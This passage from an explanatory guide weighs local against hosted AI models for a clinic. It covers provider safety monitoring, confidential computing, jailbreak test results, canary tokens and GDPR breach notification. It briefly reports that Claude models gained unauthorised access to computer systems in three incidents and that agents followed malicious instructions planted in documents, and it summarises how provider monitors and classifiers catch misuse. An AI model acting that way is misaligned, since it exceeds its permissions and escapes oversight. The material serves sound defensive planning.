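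| Staff skill | Someone to secure, update and back up the server | The same, apart from the hardware | Someone who can set up the certificate check | Someone to maintain the filter and read samples |
| Quality | Whatever fits on the machine | Up to the best open-weight models, at a price | Mostly open-weight models | The best closed models |

Data sensitivity is the first consideration because it can rule out some options. Some governments have already set such limits for their own staff. Taiwan's October 2023 guidelines bar officials from giving personal or confidential information to generative AI, but allow closed models on government premises, depending on how secret the data are. Under Hong Kong's July 2026 guide, officials should not enter personal data into external AI platforms.

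Staff skill can change the result. A local server that nobody maintains may well be less safe than a careful provider, as the thousands of open Ollama servers suggest. An organisation with nobody to maintain a server should choose an option from the two right-hand columns, or pay a firm to run the machine and add that firm to its inventory.

To test quality, the clinic can have a small local model and an outside model answer the same 50 invented letters, then ask its doctors to compare the replies without knowing which model wrote them. If the doctors see no difference that matters, the clinic can draft and check replies on a Spark in its own office for about $237 a month plus staff time. If the local replies are worse, the clinic can still use the Spark to rewrite letters before sending them to an outside model.

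## Whether local models give up safety monitoring

If the clinic drafts its letters on a machine in its own office, no provider receives them, so no provider can check them for abuse. This is the main safety objection to local models, and it applies in part to every measure that keeps text from a provider. How much an organisation loses depends on what it wants monitoring to catch:

- people who misuse a model, for example to commit fraud or break into computers
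- a model that misbehaves, for example an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop
- intruders, who may use a stolen key or plant instructions in a document

### Who can see what

| | Ordinary hosting | ZDR | Confidential computing | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by people | The provider's software checks each request and can compare stored ones. Staff can read some of them. | The provider's software checks each request during processing but can't look back. | Only checks that run inside the protected machine can read the text. | Only the organisation can check. |
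| Misbehaviour by the model | The provider sees what its own model received and wrote. The organisation sees the whole run. | The same, but the provider sees one call at a time. | The organisation sees the whole run. The provider sees only what the built-in checks report. | The organisation sees the whole run, including all of the model's reasoning. |
| Intrusion | The provider can notice odd use of an account from the text, the times and the volume. | The provider still has the times and volume, but not the earlier text. | The provider has only the times and volume. | The organisation watches its own server, and nobody else does. |

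Even under ordinary hosting, no single provider in a multi-company pipeline sees a whole run. The clinic's checking company, for example, never sees the final reply. The logging service stores every model call, but the clinic hired it to keep records, not to look for abuse. The clinic is therefore already best placed to notice a misbehaving model, wherever that model runs.

Sending less in each prompt also leaves the provider less to check. When the orchestrator resends the whole history, each call includes the earlier steps, so the provider's software can check them even under ZDR. If the clinic trims the history to protect patients, the software no longer has that context.

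### What the large providers do with the text

Most of the checking is automatic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists content filters, language models that check a text against written instructions, and classifiers, which are programs trained to sort texts into categories such as harmful and harmless. Some checks run while the model answers and can block the answer, and others run later. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used more powerful classifiers offline to find attempts to defeat its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* lists both manual and automated analysis.

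When OpenAI finds abuse, it may disable the account, ban the same user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones, according to *Our commitment to community safety*, an OpenAI statement reposted by The AI Brief.

Providers say they need to compare requests over time because some attacks are spread over many requests that may each look like ordinary research. This requires some record of earlier requests. Anthropic therefore tightened its terms for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, it keeps all prompts and answers for these models, which now include Claude Fable 5.2, for at least 30 days, even when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Organisations can still use older Claude models with zero data retention. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused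 Alternative* reports that Anthropic expected the change to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example when an automated system flags one, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless they are flagged or the law requires keeping them.

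An organisation with ZDR has to turn on retention before it can use these models. It can turn it on in one workspace and leave ZDR on in the others, so the clinic could keep patients' letters out of the workspace that stores text. Anthropic has also given some customers temporary permission to use the models with ZDR for their own internal applications. Real-time classifiers and enforcement still cover all of these customers' traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the permission.

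OpenAI still offers zero data retention (ZDR) for its newest models. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company's existing checks under ZDR look at each interaction separately. The one exception to deletion is that OpenAI keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material. Staff review these images.

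OpenAI and Anthropic are also introducing systems that compare requests over time without giving company staff access to the text. OpenAI's is called Private Safety Processing, and Anthropic's, announced in September, is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS).

| | Anthropic's default for its most capable models | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's ZDR | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
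| Where the text is stored | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses this | Not stored, apart from flagged images | With the customer, or at OpenAI under keys that the customer controls |
| Does software compare requests over time? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who can read flagged text | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | Nobody at OpenAI, apart from flagged images | The customer's staff |
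| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | The customer | OpenAI, as a limited signal | The customer in full, and OpenAI as a category and a severity |

Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) with more than 100 customers and planned to make it broadly available this autumn, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. EFS is free, but customers pay their cloud company for storage. The clinic would have to add that company to its inventory. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

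### What the misuse reports can't show

Providers publish reports of the abuse they stop. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, including MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. No single customer could have seen that pattern. Anthropic's announcement of EFS describes attempts at fraud, sophisticated cyberattacks and the use of credentials stolen from business customers.

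These accounts are good evidence that providers catch some serious abuse, but they cover only cases that a company found on its own service and chose to publish. They can't show how many abusers the company missed, how many innocent customers it flagged, or what happens on models it doesn't host. Outsiders usually can't check the accounts, because the evidence is customers' private text.

This argument depends on how many cases a provider found only because it had stored the text. If classifiers that check one request at a time would have caught nearly all the cases it found, 30 days of storage adds little. Neither Anthropic's retention pages nor OpenAI's announcement includes that number.

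Attackers also have alternatives to a monitored service. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to the news site CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold model access. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

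Provider monitoring can do nothing about open models, because their makers never see what people do with them. It can help with illegally resold access, which still runs through a provider's computers, often under a stolen account. Monitoring may also push some attackers towards weaker models. That would help, since the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, but the centre found that weaker models are good enough for many attacks.

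### What an organisation can do for itself

An organisation that runs its own model can record everything the model does, which an outside provider cannot. A useful log for the clinic would show which staff member started a run, which model version answered, what each tool received and returned, and whether anyone overrode a check. The clinic can also record a local model's full reasoning, while many commercial services show only a summary.

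This matters most for misbehaviour by agents. OpenAI wrote in July that checking individual actions is no longer enough for models that work alone for hours, days or weeks, because their intent becomes clear only over the whole task. Anthropic reported the same month that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The clinic's pipeline has five short steps and can take no action beyond a search, so ordinary code can enforce most of its limits. An organisation that lets an agent change files or send messages needs someone to read the records of whole runs.

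Safety classifiers that run locally are freely available. Meta's Llama Guard 3, from 2024, labels a text as safe or unsafe using a list of hazards such as violent crime and self-harm. On Meta's own English test set, it reached an F1 score of 0.939 and wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless texts. GPT-4, in the same role, scored 0.805 and wrongly flagged 15.2%. Llama Guard had an advantage because Meta trained it on the same categories that the test used.

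If that error rate applied to the clinic, checking one reply for each of its 1,000 monthly letters would produce about 40 false alarms a month, which a member of staff could review in two hours at three minutes each. But if only one letter in 1,000 involved real misuse, about one alarm in 41 would be genuine, and people stop reading alarms carefully when almost all are false. The clinic's false alarm rate would probably be higher, because patients write about overdoses, sexual health and self-harm for ordinary medical reasons.

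Classifiers that follow a written policy suit a clinic better, since the clinic could write a rule against replies that mention another patient. OpenAI released two such classifiers, called gpt-oss-safeguard, with open weights in October 2025. In OpenAI's tests, which applied several policies to each text, the larger one got every policy right for 46.3% of the texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. The result suggests that a local classifier need not be worse than a rented model, but also that neither should decide alone.

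Large providers need much lower false-alarm rates because they handle so much traffic. In January 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers on 10,000 artificial attempts to get forbidden weapons information from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing power. The 0.38-point increase is not directly comparable with Llama Guard's 4.0%, because it concerns a narrow subject and counts only additional refusals.

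Human review is the easiest part for the clinic to replace, because staff already read every reply. They look for medical mistakes, though, and may need instructions to also look for replies that answer a question nobody asked or include another patient's details.

### What only a provider can do

A single organisation can't see activity across a provider's other customers. If one attacker uses keys stolen from 40 companies, each company sees only a little unusual traffic, but the provider sees that it is all one campaign and can warn them.

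Large providers also pay for information that a clinic would have little reason to buy. Anthropic said in 2025 that it hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of attacks on its safeguards, and paid substantial rewards to people who reported serious weaknesses. It also vetted the organisations to which it gave less restricted access.

A provider can also cut off a user's access. The clinic can close an employee's account on its own server, but the employee can download the same model at home. Once a maker publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back.

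When an organisation uses a local model, the loss that matters most in practice is outside monitoring for intruders. The provider of a hosted model may notice someone using a clinic's API key at three in the morning from another continent. A local model has no such key to steal, but if an intruder gets into the server, the clinic has to notice by itself.

### How well the models themselves refuse

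Monitoring backs up a model's own training to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have compared how well open-weight and closed models refuse them. In January 2025, Cisco's security researchers sent 50 harmful requests to each of six models, using an automated method designed to get past refusals.

| Model | Weights | Share of harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 100% |
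| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 96% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 36% |
| o1-preview | Closed | 26% |

The open-weight models did worst, but the closed ones varied widely, and GPT-4o was closer to Llama than to o1-preview. The choice of open-weight model also matters a great deal. When Cisco tested eight of them in longer conversations in November 2025, between 26% and 93% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

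The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones in September 2025. When it used a common technique for defeating safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The American models in the evaluation as a whole included one with open weights, OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the difference may have as much to do with the developer as with whether the weights are open.

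The centre also tested agents that came across malicious instructions while working on a user's task. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the instructions than agents running on American frontier models. This is the most relevant result for the clinic, because its staff are unlikely to ask for help with a crime, but any stranger can send it a letter containing malicious instructions.

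All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do much better or worse. The tests also measure refusals, which anyone who holds an open-weight model's weights can remove by retraining it. An honest operator has no reason to do this, so the results are a fair guide to what the clinic would get, provided that it tests the exact version it installs.

### Monitoring as another copy

Monitoring also makes leaks possible. If the drafting provider stores every prompt for 30 days, it holds roughly 1,000 of the clinic's letters at any time, and a thief who got into the store would have them all. Together AI's stolen samples and MiniMax's link scanner both show that text or links kept for a provider's own purposes can end up with people the customer never chose. If the provider flags a letter by mistake, it may also keep that letter longer and have a person read it.

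Anthropic reduces this risk by restricting access, keeping a log that reviewers can't alter and deleting data after a fixed period. This protects data better than keeping samples where a coding agent's mistake can expose them. But customers can't inspect most of these controls themselves, and none of them helps against an attacker who copies requests as they arrive.

The same objection applies to an organisation's own logs. If the clinic records every local run so that it can spot misuse, it creates a new file of all its patients' letters, which its administrators can read. It can reduce this risk by deleting the text after a few weeks and keeping the times, user names and tool requests for longer.

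Shrinking prompts to leave out identifying details reduces what a leak exposes while preserving most of the information needed for safety monitoring. A stolen store of letters shortened this way would contain many questions about diabetes medicine but very few names. A classifier that looks for dangerous content would lose little useful information, because it doesn't need to know who the patient is.

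### Checks inside protected hardware

Confidential computing may let a provider check text without its staff reading it. The model processes unencrypted text inside a protected machine, as the security company Irregular explains in its summary of a paper it wrote with Anthropic. A classifier in the same machine could therefore process the text too and send out only an alert.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, would make this a general rule. Every run of a model would have to pass through access controls, safety filters and an audit log inside the protected hardware. The hardware's certificate would show that the checks were in place, so no inspector would have to read the prompts. MIRI considers this more practical than a purely mathematical proof that a given model produced a given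 answer, because such proofs slow a model down by several orders of magnitude.

Companies are now testing parts of this idea. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November that a small group of customers had begun testing Private Inference. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it relies on confidential computing, and that OpenAI is adding capacity but has given no date for a general release. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes it as one of two parts of a business package. The other, ZDR with Private Safety Processing, is supposed to let OpenAI enforce its rules without seeing the text. OpenAI still classes Private Inference as an alpha, an early test version, and has not announced a price.

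Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes similar research. Anthropic also wants to use the technique to protect its model weights from theft, so it has a reason to build such systems even if customers don't ask for them.

An alert on its own reveals very little. If there were 20 categories and four levels of severity, there would be 80 possible alerts, so each would carry about 6.3 bits (log₂ 80), slightly more than one letter of the alphabet. But OpenAI also knows which account the alert came from and when. An alert marked "self-harm, severe" just after the clinic sent a letter would reveal something sensitive about one of the clinic's patients, even without the patient's name.

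Several problems remain. Software has to decrypt text to check it, so a customer who holds the keys must either run the checks on its own machines or release the keys to a machine it has verified. Every safety program also adds code inside the protected machine, and that code may contain flaws. NEAR AI's attacker needed only flaws in the program that served the models and in the proxy in front of it. Safety teams want to change their detectors quickly when a new attack appears, but each change alters the program's fingerprint, and somebody has to examine the new version before customers can rely on it. Publishing the detector's code for that examination would also let abusers study it. Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such technology can improve both privacy and safety, but counts software updates, incidents and appeals among the open problems.

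Appeals are difficult because the provider has only the alert. If OpenAI suspends the clinic's account over a misread letter, the clinic has to find the letter in its own records and decide whether to show it to OpenAI. A customer that keeps no logs would have no evidence to support its appeal. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who says that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it. Gogia also thinks the design is feasible and that proving it works will be the hard part.

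### The operator's interest and the public's

The clinic itself loses little by giving up a provider's monitoring, because it knows its staff by name, a person reads every reply, and its pipeline can't do much harm. It does lose an outside warning of intrusion, which it can partly replace by securing the server, but no provider holds its letters.

The public has a different interest, stopping people who use AI to hurt others. The clinic's choice hardly affects that, because someone planning a fraud can already download an open model, and sending the clinic's letters through a provider's classifiers would not make that person easier to catch. The public does lose some protection when a service offers strong privacy to anyone who signs up, because abusers can sign up too.

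The two new monitoring systems differ in who receives alert information. Under EFS, alerts go to the customer. That works well if the customer is the victim, as with a stolen key or a dishonest employee, but badly if the customer is the abuser. Anthropic can reduce the risk by choosing who is eligible, and it worked on the design with large banks and other well-known companies. Under OpenAI's system, OpenAI also receives each alert's category and severity and can use them to decide whether to act against the customer.

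Private inference could also put text out of reach of the police and the courts. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that nobody can subpoena queries from a provider that has no access to them. Private inference would have protected the millions of ordinary people whose chats OpenAI had to preserve for a copyright case. It would also protect a criminal's chats, unless the customer kept a copy that a court could order it to hand over.

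Some people distrust any monitoring. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* warned that governments could easily turn privacy-preserving monitoring into a tool that destroys privacy. Another reader favoured confidential services, because users of the big chatbots already give their secrets to a large company and have little protection if it misuses them. Whether monitoring is useful or becomes surveillance would depend on the list of things the detector looks for. A certificate can show that the list has not changed, but people still have to decide what belongs on it.

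An organisation that offers a local model to outsiders takes on some of the responsibility for protecting the public. If the clinic put a chatbot on its website and ran it on its office machine, no provider would be checking what strangers did with it. The clinic would need its own real-time classifier, logs and means of blocking users.

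## Testing for leaks and responding when one is found

After all the changes, the clinic's server should send the drafting provider two of the 12 items in each letter, and the router should use only ZDR providers. A software update, a new model or a changed default can undo either safeguard without anyone noticing, so the clinic has to keep testing.

### Checking what leaves the server

The clinic can run a batch of invented letters through the working pipeline and record what goes out, which takes two logs. The orchestrator can save the text of each request before encrypting it, but its log leaves out requests from other programs on the server. The firewall log lists every outside address that the server contacted, including those used by update checks and crash reports, but not the contents of encrypted requests.

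Every address in the firewall log should belong to a company in the inventory. If one doesn't, the clinic has found a recipient that nobody listed. If a company in the inventory received nothing, the test probably skipped a path, such as the retry after a failed call.

Each invented letter should contain unique values, such as a patient number the clinic has never issued, so that a simple search finds every exact copy. Someone also has to read for reworded copies. The clinic passes if the drafting and checking calls contain only the diagnosis and the medicine, and the search query contains only the medicine.

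A leak test should record messages between models, tool inputs, shared memory and logs as well as final answers. In *AgentLeak*, checking only the final answers would have missed leaks in about 42% of runs.

### Testing the privacy settings

Opting out of training in OpenRouter's account settings excludes providers that train on prompts, but not those that only store them, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese news guide to the November incidents. To exclude providers that store prompts, a developer has to limit requests to zero data retention (ZDR) endpoints or change a second setting, which allows providers to collect data by default.

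The clinic can send the same invented request many times with the setting off and then on, and compare which providers answered. For a stricter test, it can request a model that no ZDR provider offers. With the setting on, that request should fail, and an answer would mean the setting doesn't work.

Both tests rely on the router's own record of which provider answered, and that record can be unreliable. Tangle, another router, forwards some requests to companies that report for themselves which provider they use. It can't verify those reports, so it leaves these companies out of ZDR routing, according to its documentation, *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)*. The test results also go out of date when a router changes its list of ZDR providers, as OpenRouter did in November.

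### Planting canaries

To learn what happens to its data beyond the first company, the clinic can plant canary tokens, as Dragos did in its two million prompts. It puts a different decoy in each invented letter and keeps the list matching decoys to requests on a machine the pipeline can't reach. A key to an empty cloud account attracts thieves looking for credentials. A long, random email address for the invented patient is closer to the clinic's real worry, because anyone who writes to it has probably seen the letter.

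A decoy in an ordinary drafting call reaches the router, the drafting provider and the logging service, so if someone later uses it, any of the three could have leaked it. The clinic can narrow this down by turning off logging for some test letters and sending others directly to the provider.

Someone should also use a decoy on purpose every few months. Otherwise, the lack of an alert may only mean that the alarm is broken.

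### How to read a canary result

Suppose a thief copies some requests and tries the secrets in some of those copies. Let *p* be the share of all requests for which both things happen. The chance that at least one of *n* canaries reveals the thief is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.5% and the clinic plants 600 canaries, the chance of detecting theft is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 95%. Detecting rarer theft takes many more canaries.

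| Share of requests copied and used | Canaries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For the clinic, 600 canaries a month means 20 invented letters a day. At the price assumed earlier, $50 for 1,000 letters, the canaries would cost $30 a month.

The clinic should treat any use of a decoy key as an incident. If the only sign is an opened decoy link, the clinic should first check whether its own security software opened it.

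If nobody uses any of the 600 decoys, *p*, the chance that a given decoy is copied and used, is probably below 0.5%. The share of requests that someone copied may be much higher. A thief who tries one secret in ten could have copied 5% of the requests, and the test can't detect someone who never tries the secrets, however many requests they copy.

The formula also assumes that each request runs the same risk independently of the others. Theft in short bursts, like the largest breach Dragos found, breaks that assumption. Suppose a thief copies everything for 3.6 consecutive hours in a 30-day month, or 0.5% of the time. If the clinic sends all 600 canaries within a single hour, the chance that this hour overlaps with the theft is under 1%. If it sends one every 72 minutes throughout the month, three fall within the theft. Spacing the canaries evenly is much better than sending a batch, although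 a burst shorter than 72 minutes could still fall between two canaries.

The same formula gives the number of recorded runs a person should read. If one run in 100 leaks an unneeded field, reading 50 runs gives about a 40% chance of seeing a leak, and reading 300 gives 95%.

### The first hours

When the clinic finds a leak, it should first stop the flow by turning off the route in the orchestrator, along with any retry rule that would reopen it and the rating button if it sends text to the same company. *Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) lists preserving evidence before containing the risk, but the clinic can do both at once if it turns the route off without deleting anything. It should immediately export its traces and the router's records, before their retention periods end, and ask the provider to keep the access logs that show what the intruder took.

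The next job is to replace exposed credentials. Atlas Cloud told users of the affected MiniMax models to look for keys, passwords and private links in the models' answers and in their own prompts. The clinic's letters contain no keys, but the keys to its accounts with the router and the model companies can also leak. NEAR AI found that its November intrusion had exposed two customers' keys in its logs. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that hackers stole customers' secrets from Fireworks AI, an AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers. Since the route is already off, the clinic can cancel its old keys immediately.

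### Finding out who is affected

Nobody can replace a leaked diagnosis, so the clinic has to warn the patients whose letters leaked. Identifying them can be difficult. Notion, which makes an online workspace, was one of the companies affected by the Fireworks breaches. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, but that most of the transcripts were unattributable.

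The clinic can avoid this problem by keeping its own small log. For each request, the log would record the time, the letter's internal number, the provider that answered and the fields sent, but none of the text. The clinic could keep this log for a year or more and still delete the full traces after a few weeks.

The clinic should also get a written account from the provider of when the intruder got in, when the provider noticed, which of the clinic's requests the intruder could reach, and how the provider knows. NEAR AI's report is a useful example because it distinguishes between what the intruder downloaded, what the intruder could have watched, and what the company found no sign of. The reliability of a "no sign" finding depends on the logs, so the clinic should ask which logs cover the period.

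### What Articles 33 and 34 of the GDPR require

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or destruction of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. A leak as defined here may not qualify. If the orchestrator sends the drafting provider a phone number it does not need, the clinic has probably broken the data minimisation rule without suffering a breach. The clinic probably does have to treat it as a breach when a retry sends the letter to a company it never authorised.

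Article 33 of the GDPR requires the controller to notify its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), a controller is aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. After a first warning, it may investigate briefly before the 72 hours start, but it has to begin the investigation promptly.

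A used canary is such a warning. It doesn't prove that anyone read a real letter, because the decoy was in an invented one. But if real letters went to the same company on the same days, the clinic would probably reach reasonable certainty quickly, and a regulator might not accept weeks of further investigation.

A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The GDPR doesn't set a deadline in hours, so the contract should. The processor doesn't have to assess the risk first, and it must inform every affected customer. In principle, the EDPB treats the controller as aware once the processor has told it, so a provider's delay doesn't use up the clinic's 72 hours. The EDPB also expects controllers to have arrangements with their processors for reporting breaches, and a regulator could ask why the clinic's contract set no deadline.

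The notification to the regulator has to describe:

- the breach, with the approximate number of people and records
- a contact person
- the likely consequences
- what the controller has done or plans to do

The controller can send these details in stages and faces no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. If it notifies after 72 hours, it must explain the delay. Failing to notify can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

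Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, mainly so they can protect themselves. If a thief takes well-encrypted data but not the key, the controller usually doesn't have to notify anyone. The clinic's shortened prompts aren't encrypted, but a thief who reads that "a patient with type 2 diabetes takes metformin" can't tell which patient it is. The clinic could probably justify not notifying anyone, as long as no remark like the one about the ferry got through. It would still have to record the breach and its reasoning.

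### Whether the 72 hours will change

The 72-hour limit still applies as of December 2026. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would extend it to 96 hours and require controllers to notify the regulator only of breaches likely to cause a high risk. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes the package as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs.

According to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), the negotiating position that the Council of the EU announced in October would also lengthen the deadlines for reporting breaches and revise which ones controllers have to report, but no obligation has changed so far.

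### A breach disclosed four months late

In this invented case, the drafting provider discovers a theft in July but does not disclose it until November. The theft happened before the clinic started shortening its prompts, so the thief got whole letters. Together AI had a similar delay in disclosing its leak of prompts from June and July. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that the company disclosed the leak on 21 November, and that the stolen samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

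| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 21 July | An intruder copies every prompt that the drafting provider has stored in the past 30 days. |
| 24 July | The provider notices but tells no customers. |
| Monday 23 November, 10:00 | The router forwards the provider's notice, which confirms that the intruder took the clinic's prompts. The 72 hours start. |
| 23 November, by noon | The clinic turns off the drafting route, cancels its keys, exports its records and sends the provider written questions. Staff draft replies by hand. |
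| 24 November | The clinic's log shows 1,000 letters from 870 patients in those 30 days. Of these letters, 240 also name a relative. |
| 25 November | The clinic notifies the regulator, gives approximate numbers and says that more details will follow. |
| 26 November, 10:00 | The 72 hours end. The clinic posts letters to the 870 patients that morning. |
| 2 December | The provider answers in writing. The intruder also copied conversations that staff had rated, including 60 older letters. |
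| 4 December | The clinic updates the regulator and writes to 45 more patients. |

The clinic has to write to the patients because the stolen letters link their names and addresses to diagnoses and insurance numbers, which probably puts them at high risk. It should warn them about callers who know their diagnosis and suggest that they alert their insurer. The clinic has no addresses for most of the relatives, so it asks the patients to pass the warning on.

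The provider still had the 60 older letters because it keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary prompts. Its first notice didn't mention them.

The clinic met its own deadline, but the provider failed to report the breach without undue delay, and the clinic can hold the router responsible for that failure. Under the Commission's proposal, the clinic would still have had to notify the regulator, with a deadline of 10:00 on Friday 27 November.

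### What an auditor should ask for

- The inventory, with a recording of outgoing traffic from the same month and an explanation of every difference
- A sample of complete runs, including messages between models, tool inputs, memory and logs, and the name of the person who read them
- The results of the privacy-setting test, including a request that should have failed
- The canary list, with dates, routes and the last time someone set off the alarm on purpose
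- The contracts with processors, including their deadlines for reporting a breach and the current list of sub-processors
- A live demonstration that the organisation can name everyone whose data went to a given company on a given day
- The record of past breaches, including those the organisation decided not to report and why
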